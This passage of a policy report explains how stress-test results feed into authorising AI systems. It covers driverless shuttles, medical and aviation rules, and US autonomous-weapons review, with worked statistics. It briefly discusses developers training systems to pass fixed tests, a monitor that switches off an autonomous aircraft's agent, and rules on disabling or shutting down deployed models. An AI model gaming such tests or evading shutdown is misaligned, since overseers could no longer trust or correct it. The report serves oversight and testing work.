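5. The responsible official or body makes one of the decisions below.

| Decision | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Approval | The system meets every criterion in the whole operating domain that the developer asked for |
| Approval with limits | It fails only in conditions that someone can recognise and avoid |
| Repair and retest | The developer knows the cause and can fix it |
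| Refusal | It fails in conditions that nobody can recognise in time, or the residual risk is too high even with limits |

Restricting the conditions in which a system may be used works better for fog than for false records. A vehicle can measure visibility and stop, but a hospital cannot restrict a language model to error-free charts, because it does not know which charts contain errors. A developer whose system fails on misleading data will therefore usually need to fix the system, for example by adding a check on the age of each record.

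### From miss rates to a visibility limit

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle in a town at up to 50 kilometres per hour. At each of five visibility levels, its testers simulate 1,000 independent cases in which a pedestrian steps out far enough ahead for the shuttle to stop. A miss is a case in which the shuttle detects the pedestrian too late. The acceptance criterion is 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than 1%.

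| Visibility | Misses in 1,000 | Measured miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 150 metres | 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |
| 100 metres | 8 | 0.8% | 1.44% |
| 75 metres | 25 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 50 metres | 120 | 12% | 13.8% |

The shuttle meets the criterion only when visibility is at least 150 metres. The measured miss rate at 100 metres also meets it, but the true rate there could be as high as 1.44%, which is over the limit.

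More testing could lower the limit. If the team ran 10,000 cases at 100 metres and the shuttle missed 80, the measured rate would still be 0.8%, but the upper bound would fall to about 0.96% and the shuttle would pass. With only 200 cases, it could not pass at any visibility, because even with no misses the upper bound would be 1.5%.

The simulated fog may also be too easy. If track tests in real fog produce 1.5 times as many misses as the simulator, the upper bound at 150 metres rises to 1.16%, which fails, and the bound at 200 metres rises to 0.71%, which passes. The factor of 1.5 is uncertain, so a careful reviewer would ask how many track tests it came from.

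Finally, the shuttle has to measure how thick the fog is. If its visibility meter has a standard error of 15 metres, the reading must exceed the limit by 1.645 × 15, or about 25 metres, for 95% confidence that the true visibility is above the limit.

| What the team allows for | Minimum visibility |
|---|---|
| Measured miss rate only | 100 metres |
| Chance variation in the test | 150 metres |
| Also, more misses in real fog | 200 metres |
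| Also, error in the visibility meter | A reading of 225 metres |

The limit has more than doubled, although the shuttle is the same. The company could apply for a limit of 225 metres, pay for more tests, or lower the shuttle's speed in fog and test again at that speed.

*Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study by the testing company Advai, describes a similar use of failure points to set operating limits. Advai acknowledges that such testing is not exhaustive, and that someone inside the organisation has to match the failures to the risk it is willing to take. In the shuttle example, somebody chose the 1% in the criterion rather than calculating it.

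### The assurance case and the residual risk

An assurance case breaks a safety claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. The main claim here is that the shuttle is safe enough for this route when its meter reads at least 225 metres. The last column of the table lists the doubts a reviewer should raise.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects pedestrians in permitted fog | The visibility tests | The simulated pedestrians were all adults |
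| It recognises fog that is too thick | Tests of the meter and the monitor | The meter is on the roof, and the fog is near the ground |
| It stops safely when fog closes in | Fault injection during turns and at crossings | Nobody tested it with a lorry close behind |
| The simulator is realistic enough | Track tests in real fog | All the tests took place on one morning |

Every claim in this table has to be true. The authorisation forbids the shuttle to drive in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. If the monitor overlooks 5% of such fogs, the shuttle keeps driving in them and fails to detect at least 12% of the pedestrians who step out. That is at least 0.6% of the pedestrians who would step out in front of it if it drove in all such fogs.

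A system that meets the criterion leaves a residual risk. Suppose 20 pedestrians a year step out in front of the shuttle in fog just above the limit. With a miss rate of up to 0.71%, the company should expect at most 0.14 misses a year, or one every seven years. If it expands from one shuttle to 100 on similar routes, it should expect up to 14 a year. The official therefore has to know the fleet size as well as the miss rate, and might approve ten shuttles but refuse 100.

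A comparison with human drivers may help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles in the EU, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The shuttle would therefore be compared with human drivers in the same fog, and there may be little data on them.

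### Who decides

| Rules | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | A national approval authority, before sale | Adopted by vote, not yet in force |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | A national approval authority, before sale | In force since 2022, amended in 2026 |
| US vehicle safety standards | The manufacturer, subject to later checks | In force, under revision |
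| EU aviation proposals on AI | An aviation authority | Proposals |
| US guidance on medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration, before sale | Recommendations, not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The provider, or an outside assessor for some products | In force, with duties for high-risk systems postponed |

**Road vehicles.** The UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 is for countries in which an authority approves each type of vehicle, and a global technical regulation also suits countries without such approval. According to the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185, and more than a fifth of them would have to do so to stop it. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027, later than the month or so that UN News (2026) reported for the new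 rules.

Both texts centre on the assurance case, which they call a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, explains that manufacturers must define the operating domain, including weather and lighting, and support their claims with simulation, track tests and real driving. They must also monitor the vehicles in use. But the draft has no numerical performance requirements. If a vehicle's operating domain includes fog, the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle can handle it, and the authority has to judge whether the evidence is enough.

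Authorities do not yet have settled guidance for that judgement. A guidance document was still in draft in the autumn, with a vote expected in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The UK has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, according to summaries collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan has asked how to treat systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to steering, since their failures are hard to reproduce and trace to a cause.

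The EU's own rules are more specific about degraded data. As adopted in 2022, they require a driverless vehicle to recognise rain, snow, fog and poor light, and to stop safely when it reaches the limits of its operating domain. The approval authority must check how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any individual unit by feeding in signals that imitate the fault. Simulation may supplement the required physical tests but not replace them. The rules cover driverless vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, and automated valet parking, for which the European Commission added further specifications in 2026.

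The European Commission gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, showing from driving alone that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for 100 vehicles running day and night. In practice, manufacturers therefore have to rely on simulation and a safety argument.

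China will have a mandatory standard of its own, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, as GlobalAutoRegs reports.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification. The audit, described in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its judgment that certain standards do not apply to a car without permanent manual controls.

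Zoox, another robotaxi company, petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Tesla, by contrast, is carrying passengers in cars whose certification the agency is still auditing. The audit does not mean the agency has found that Tesla broke the rules.

Even if Tesla won completely, the result would reveal little about how the Cybercab drives with a blinded camera, because the federal standards cover things such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and none covers the driving software. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA is rewriting several of these standards and that the existing ones stay in force until it finishes. The agency can examine driving software under its power to investigate defects, as it has done with Tesla's low-visibility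 monitor, but that also happens after the cars are on the road.

The UN texts will not change this by themselves. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the global text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, may add chapters on safety cases and testing, and is taking comments until July 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect worsening performance, changes in the data and cyber threats. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. A tool may not need its own qualification if someone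 independently checks all of its output.

EASA's guidelines also call for complete coverage of the operating domain, according to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. If 12 conditions, such as height, speed and cloud, each have five ranges, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. An applicant would have to show which combinations cannot occur and why testing only some of the others is enough. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal would apply EASA's initial proposals to each area of aviation.

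**Medical devices.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI devices before sale. Most reach the market because their developers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. This makes review quicker, but equivalence is weak evidence of how a device handles missing data if nobody tested the older device that way. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends independent test data that represent the intended patients and clinics, separate results for relevant groups of patients, and attention to threats like poisoned training data. It sets no general pass mark. Review might therefore miss the failure of the hospital model that overlooked two thirds of the constructed injuries, unless the developer or reviewer thought to test it on such patients.

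Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans, and requires suitable measures against poisoned data and adversarial inputs. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article thus covers corrupted and misleading data, but it sets no numerical threshold for resilience, so technical standards will have to supply the detail.

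The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has entered into force, according to a headline on the page of ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but their own rules have to take it into account, and one purpose of EASA's proposals is to do this.

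*Statement 28* of an Australian government standard for agencies that use AI names stress-testing methods more plainly than most rules do. Agencies must test safety measures by fault injection and with incorrect or harmful inputs. They must also run stress tests over an extended period, including edge cases and extreme conditions. They "should" also carry out red-team testing, but this is not mandatory. The statement sets no severity levels or pass marks, so an agency could comply by running a mild test. The advantage of naming the methods is that an agency that has injected no faults has clearly not complied.

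### General-purpose models

A general-purpose language model has no fixed operating domain, so nobody can list in advance the data it will receive. Policy on these models mainly concerns dangerous abilities and companies' internal controls. In September 2026, six US companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. An audit of controls can establish whether a company tests its models and acts on the results, but it does not require any particular result.

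Three proposals in the US Congress would each set up government evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None was law in early December. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing.

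Approving a model would not make every product built on it safe. The model's developer cannot know that a hospital's receptionists copy patients' messages into the chart. The hospital, or the supplier of its prescription assistant, would still have to test the finished product by giving it false claims and outdated drug lists.

### When a change should reopen an authorisation

An authorisation applies to the system the testers examined, in the conditions they examined. A change that could make any evidence in the assurance case untrue should reopen the authorisation. The table applies this rule to the shuttle.

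| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New detection software | All the miss rates | The visibility tests, with old and new cases |
| New camera, same software | The miss rates, the fog correction and the fault tests | The visibility tests, a sample of track tests and fault injection |
| Move to a foggier town | How often the shuttle meets fog | The estimate of residual risk, and tests of local hazards |
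| New colour for the passenger seats | None | Nothing |
| No change, but more misses than expected | The simulator or the test cases | An investigation, with tighter limits until it ends |

New software still needs a retest when its total score is better. Suppose it reduces the misses at 100 metres from eight to five, but four of the five are children whom the old software detected. The shuttle then has a new fault, which testers can find only by comparing the two versions case by case.

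Moving the shuttle to a foggier town can matter as much as altering the shuttle itself, because the same miss rate in fog then leads to more misses. An authority that checked only the software version would not detect this increase.

The EU's driverless-vehicle rules require manufacturers to report any change to the sensors or how they are installed, which the authority must then assess. The certificate for the manufacturer's safety management lasts at most three years. Software is harder to regulate this way because developers may update it every few weeks. If each review took three months, a developer would have to either group its fixes into fewer updates or leave known faults in vehicles on the road while it waited.

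One solution is to approve some changes in advance. The FDA's final guidance from December 2024 describes a plan that lists the developer's intended changes, how each will be tested and the result each must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. For the shuttle, such a plan might allow retraining on new images if no upper bound in the visibility table rises and the software passes tests on new cases. It would not cover a new type of camera.

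In an October 2026 proposal to a UN working group, the Netherlands suggested that authorities check how a developer manages its data, testing and changes, so that they need not reapprove a model after every update. This is workable for small updates, but a well-run company can still release a bad one. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argues that safety claims must remain valid as software and operating domains change. An authority could accept the company's process and also test a random sample of its updates to check that its safety claims still hold.

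### Fixed pass marks or case-by-case arguments

Regulators disagree about how much should depend on fixed tests. The EU's rules contain some. If another vehicle cuts in, the driverless vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, ρ is the reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a speed difference of 60 kilometres per hour, the result is 1.64 seconds. The requirement applies in all environmental conditions, provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Anyone can repeat such a test on two vehicles and see whether either fails.

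Developers can also train specifically for a fixed test. Networks trained on blurred images improved on blur but hardly at all on noise, so passing a test in one published fog condition would be weak evidence of performance in others. A fixed pass mark can also be wrong for a particular system. A limit of 225 metres is sensible for the shuttle but might be needlessly strict for a street sweeper moving at walking pace.

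The UN texts mostly take the other approach. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This lets a manufacturer match its evidence to the vehicle and a reviewer ask about dangers no standard test includes, but the result depends on the reviewer's skill, time and independence. Consumer Reports warns that, without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. It also wants objective criteria.

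Differences between reviewers matter more if a developer can choose among them. Suppose each of three authorities independently has a 70% chance of noticing a serious gap in an argument. If the developer can apply to all three, and approval by one is valid everywhere, the chance that at least one overlooks the gap is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Authorities can reduce this risk by allowing only one application and sharing their refusals.

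The dispute over fixed tests and safety cases is partly about legal systems. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to know exactly what they are certifying. An open-ended safety case fits better where an authority reviews the evidence before sale. In either system, a few fixed tests can serve as a minimum, while the safety case covers what they leave out. The authority can make the tests harder to game by publishing the range of conditions, such as visibilities from 50 to 300 metres, and choosing the exact fog, pedestrian and fault on the day of the test.

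## How test results enter military authorisation

In the military, the same department usually orders, tests, approves and uses a weapon, whereas a civil regulator approves vehicles that other organisations build and run. Military reviewers therefore need some independence from the people who want the weapon. The tests also need an opponent who adapts, because an enemy will try to create the conditions in which the weapon fails.

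The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, as a homing missile does when fired at a particular formation of ships.

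The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the primer, this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but do not have to control it by hand.

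### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Every weapon the directive covers must undergo realistic testing, whichever purchasing route the department uses. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator.

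A fixed set of test cases is much less informative when the opponent can adapt. Suppose a weapon correctly ignores 95% of decoy designs. An enemy who tries 20 independent designs has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of finding at least one that works, and can then build only that one. Testing against a red team that can change its decoys after each day's results gives a better estimate of this danger than testing against a stock of standard decoys.

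The Department of Defense directive's definition of failure covers most kinds of bad data. It includes degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys, along with human error and coding mistakes. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive rules out doing so by never engaging targets. A weapon that held fire whenever its data were imperfect would therefore not pass.

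The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets no numbers for them. It asks for testing to a standard that matches the possible consequences of an unintended attack. As with the civil safety cases, a lot depends on who reviews the evidence.

### Two senior reviews

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, meaning operational use rather than tests or exercises.

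| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | The tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions |
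| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Displays, training and procedures have demonstrated it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use |
| Correction | No requirement | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

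The early review is valuable because the design is still easy to change. An official who asks before development how a drone will behave without satellite navigation can still require a second way of finding its position. By contrast, the engineers who analysed the XQ-58A shortly before it flew could not easily change the limits at which its monitor switched the agent off.

The requirement to monitor data inputs is unusual among the rules for autonomous systems. It is useful because a weapon can pass every test with a current map and become dangerous a year later if nobody updates the map.

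### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles or drones, under an operator's supervision, when an attack is very fast or very large;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

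Weapons that don't need the vice chairman's approval must still pass the tests. For example, a gun that shoots down drones over a base must still undergo realistic trials.

The second exemption relies on the operator's supervision, which a large attack may make impossible. If 20 drones flying at 30 metres per second appear 600 metres away, they arrive in 20 seconds, which gives a single operator an average of one second per drone. Testers should therefore measure whether operators can stop a wrong shot at that pace, not only whether the control panel lets them.

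The directive applies only to weapons. Planning software such as Maven, which US forces were using at the time of the Minab school strike, appears to fall outside it, although a bad target list can do as much harm as a badly aimed weapon.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. As worded, the waiver covers the review and its approvals but not the separate testing section. A commander might therefore receive a weapon that testers have examined but the three officials have not. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Until the end of 2029, an earlier act also requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

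### Retesting after a change

After the initial operational tests, changes to a weapon must undergo suitable testing to check that they have not weakened its critical safety features. The testers look in particular for new operating states, such as searching, tracking, attacking and returning. The directive also uses a state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between states.

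A system with n states has up to n(n − 1) transitions between them, so a drone with four states has at most 12. If an update adds a fifth state, in which the drone waits for a lost data link to return, the maximum rises to 20. The eight possible new transitions include one from waiting straight to attacking. Testing the waiting state alone would miss a fault in that transition. The directive therefore allows for a new operational test of the whole system when the matrix changes.

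A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A new enemy jammer does not trigger this review if nobody has modified the weapon. However, the directive also requires monitoring for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, which could include a new jammer.

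Rapid reprogramming conflicts with thorough retesting. If engineers can correct a fault overnight but the tests take a month, commanders must choose between a weapon with a known fault and one with an untested repair. The directive recommends automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, and these tools shorten the delay if the simulator is accurate for the new conditions.

### Task-based certification

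The autonomous-systems guidebook that the Department of Defense published in September 2025 describes task-based certification, in which a system gets approval for particular tasks first and for more as the evidence grows. Human operators qualify in a similar way. Testers break a mission into tasks, choose measures such as accuracy, time and safety for each, and try the system in realistic scenarios with threats and unexpected events.

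The table applies the idea to an invented driverless supply truck. The acceptance criterion is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Task | Independent runs | Failures | 95% upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a lead vehicle by day | 600 | 0 | 0.5% | Certify |
| Follow a lead vehicle at night | 600 | 1 | 0.8% | Certify |
| Follow by day with satellite navigation jammed | 600 | 2 | 1.05% | Not yet |
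| Choose its own route by day | 150 | 0 | 2.0% | Not yet |

The army could use this truck in convoys now, before engineers finish its route planning. Officials can also withhold permission for tasks in which the system has not proved trustworthy. The guidebook lists finding design flaws earlier, shortening development cycles and increasing user acceptance among the benefits. However, realistic scenarios take time and money to build, and judging complex decisions is partly subjective.

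The greatest danger is that someone uses the system for a task it has not passed tests for. A convoy commander whose lead vehicle breaks down may set the truck to navigate on its own, because leaving the supplies behind seems worse. The enemy can also push the truck outside its certified conditions by switching on a jammer. The certified limit on jamming is useful only if the truck detects that its position estimate is wrong and if stopping is acceptable, which it may not be under fire.

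A list of certified tasks can also suggest more than the tests support. The truck has passed at night and may later pass under jamming, but nobody has tested the two conditions together. A mission of five tasks that each fail less than 1% of the time could still fail up to 5% of the time, not counting faults that appear when the truck switches between tasks.

For weapons, the directive requires commanders to use a system in ways consistent with its testing, certification and approval. A software lock would enforce this more reliably than a written rule, but it could prevent sensible improvisation in an emergency. A lock that a senior officer can release, and that automatically records each release, may be a better design. Testers could use the records to see which task soldiers most want next.

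The guidebook recommends a final test of the whole mission alongside other crewed and uncrewed systems, with combined threats as well as single ones. It acknowledges that some enemy actions are hard to simulate. It also suggests plotting failures over time to estimate when a system will be ready. One common model for such a curve is

N(t) = λ · t^β

where N is the total number of failures after t hours of testing, and β is below 1 if the system is improving. The failure rate at time t is λβ · t^(β−1).

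Suppose a drone fails 20 times in its first 100 hours of testing and another 20 times in the next 300. This fits λ = 2 and β = 0.5, so the current rate is 1/√400, or one failure in 20 hours. The average over all 400 hours is one failure in 10 hours, which is too pessimistic because it includes faults that the engineers have since repaired. If the trend continues, the drone will reach one failure in 50 hours after 2,500 hours of testing. But a curve from a test range without jamming does not predict how the drone will perform once jamming starts, because, as the guidebook warns, most such models ignore changes in the environment.

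### The policy changes of 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law, including testing requirements. Because the directive is department policy rather than law, the board appears able to waive its test rules, even though the deputy secretary's waiver leaves them in place. The board can't waive requirements set by Congress, such as the rule that a major weapons programme must complete its initial operational tests before full-rate production.

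The strategy also set a target of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their public release. That is enough time to run thousands of automated tests on a language model, including paired tests with false or outdated documents, but it leaves little time for a red-team exercise with real staff, followed by repairs and a retest. A sensible plan would have the test cases, simulators and red team ready before the release, and restrict the model to low-risk tasks until the retest is finished.

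The administration also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational test office by about two thirds. Under the directive, this office sets standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and decides which later changes need further testing. Much of the retesting happens only "as directed" by the office. With fewer staff, the office might order less retesting even if the rules stayed the same.

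In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that it speeds up the military's adoption of AI, orders an update of the autonomous weapons directive and bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes it as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. The ban on disabling models protects commanders from losing a tool during an operation. Units therefore also need their own way to shut down a faulty model, and testers should try that shutdown method under realistic conditions.

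The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until early September, to revise the directive. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, or what a revised version would require of testers. The law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but notifying them does not make the text public. The January 2023 version therefore remains the best public guide to the rules.

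Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the existing definitions. Changing the definitions could weaken the tests even if the section on testing stayed the same, because they determine which weapons go to senior review. If the department counted a drone as semi-autonomous because an operator had approved a broad class of targets, that drone would avoid the review. The current text prevents this by stating that a general class, such as a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group.

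### The bills in Congress

A proposal from Senator Mark Kelly goes furthest on stress testing. It would require an independent red team to assess certain weapons under jamming, spoofing and lost communications before the military fields them. An enemy is likely to create these conditions, and an independent team would face less pressure to report good results. The requirement would still need to fix the severity of the tests, because a weapon could easily pass against a weak jammer ten kilometres away. Kelly also added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

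Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a wider framework. The Senate Armed Services Committee largely adopted their language in the draft defence authorisation act it finished on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would write the department's review process into law, with requirements for validation and testing, a list of prohibited uses and a central repository of incidents (Breaking Defense, 2026). The department could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting its own directive.

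The incident repository would help testers choose realistic scenarios. To calculate failure rates, they would also need to know how often units used each weapon.

The House committee's version would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The directive would then cover software that proposes targets, for which outdated records are a greater danger than jamming. A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

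Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the 2027 defence authorisation act, then still a bill, on 8 December. The chapter on research and testing in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, regional test hubs, an alternative test pathway for some programmes, and test corridors for small drones. No section title in that chapter mentions the review of autonomous weapons, so if the Senate's language survived, it is in another part of the bill.

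The previous year's act already contains some relevant duties. According to the Institute for Law & AI, these include a framework for assessing AI models and the policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

### Speed or more testing

Officials who want faster approval argue that delay also leads to deaths, because cheap drones threaten soldiers now and weapons still being tested cannot protect them. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A November memo aimed to reform the Pentagon's long approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The new Autonomous Warfare Command is also meant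 to address a purchasing system that lags behind the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

Another argument for speed is that test results can go out of date. If an enemy changes its drones every few weeks, a year of careful testing gives a very good estimate of a weapon's performance against last year's drones, which may differ from those now in use. Early use by a few units can supply more relevant data.

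Critics reply that haste can put unsafe or unlawful systems into use. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, asks Congress for robust guardrails that protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Some critics add that soldiers do not use equipment they do not trust.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that a weapon would prevent B deaths a month, that a test would take m months, and that the weapon has a serious flaw with probability q. The flaw would cause H deaths before anyone withdrew the weapon, and the test would find it with probability d. Testing first saves lives if

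q · d · H > m · B

With q = 20%, d = 80% and H = 30, the test prevents 4.8 deaths on average. If the weapon would prevent two deaths a month, a two-month test allows four deaths and is worthwhile, but a three-month test allows six and is not. If the test finds only 40% of flaws, it prevents just 2.4 deaths and is worthwhile only if it takes less than about five weeks. Officials tend to stress B, while critics tend to stress q and H. Both groups should want a larger d and a smaller m, which require good simulators, test ranges and trained staff. Cutting the test office's budget would reduce speed as well as safety if it left programmes waiting for testers.

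Testing a weapon before fielding it can prevent more deaths than fielding it immediately if good results make soldiers trust it more. Suppose a weapon would prevent two deaths a month if soldiers always used it, but they use it 40% of the time without test results and 90% of the time with good ones. Fielding it immediately prevents 9.6 deaths in the first year. Fielding it after a three-month test prevents 1.8 deaths a month for the remaining nine months, or 16.2 in total. These percentages are invented, but the Department of Defense guidebook also states that demonstrated competence is expected to increase acceptance.

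The case for fielding a weapon quickly is strongest when it defends an occupied base against drones, because its errors mostly waste ammunition and the base would otherwise be hit. The case is much weaker for a weapon that selects people as targets in a city, because a flaw could kill many civilians and nobody may notice it for some time. Task-based certification lets the department treat the two weapons differently and field a weapon early for the tasks in which it has already passed testing.

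### Allies and the United Nations

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI resemble the US ones. Both require AI systems to have well-defined uses and to be tested and assured within those uses throughout their lives. Each NATO member still runs its own approval process, so tests can differ greatly between countries. In a joint operation, one country's certified drone may depend on position data from another country's untested software.

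The UK's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, including non-weapon systems such as planning software, and makes named senior officers responsible for AI risks. The US directive is narrower but more precise about which officials must approve a weapon and when.

In 2023, the US State Department issued a non-binding political declaration on the military use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. The declaration calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses, and for checks that systems that keep learning have not lost their safety features.

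Countries have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, most recently in November 2026. Guiding principles from 2019 state that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of such weapons, but they don't specify test conditions or pass marks. The convention works by consensus, so a single member could block a binding requirement, such as one to test weapons under jamming. Compliance would also be difficult to verify, because publishing where a weapon fails would show enemies how to defeat it.

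About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The US government has opposed one, arguing that automated target identification can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Testers could check this for a particular weapon by comparing it with human operators who face the same decoys, jamming and outdated maps. The comparison would not resolve the objection that machines should not select people as targets, however accurate they are.
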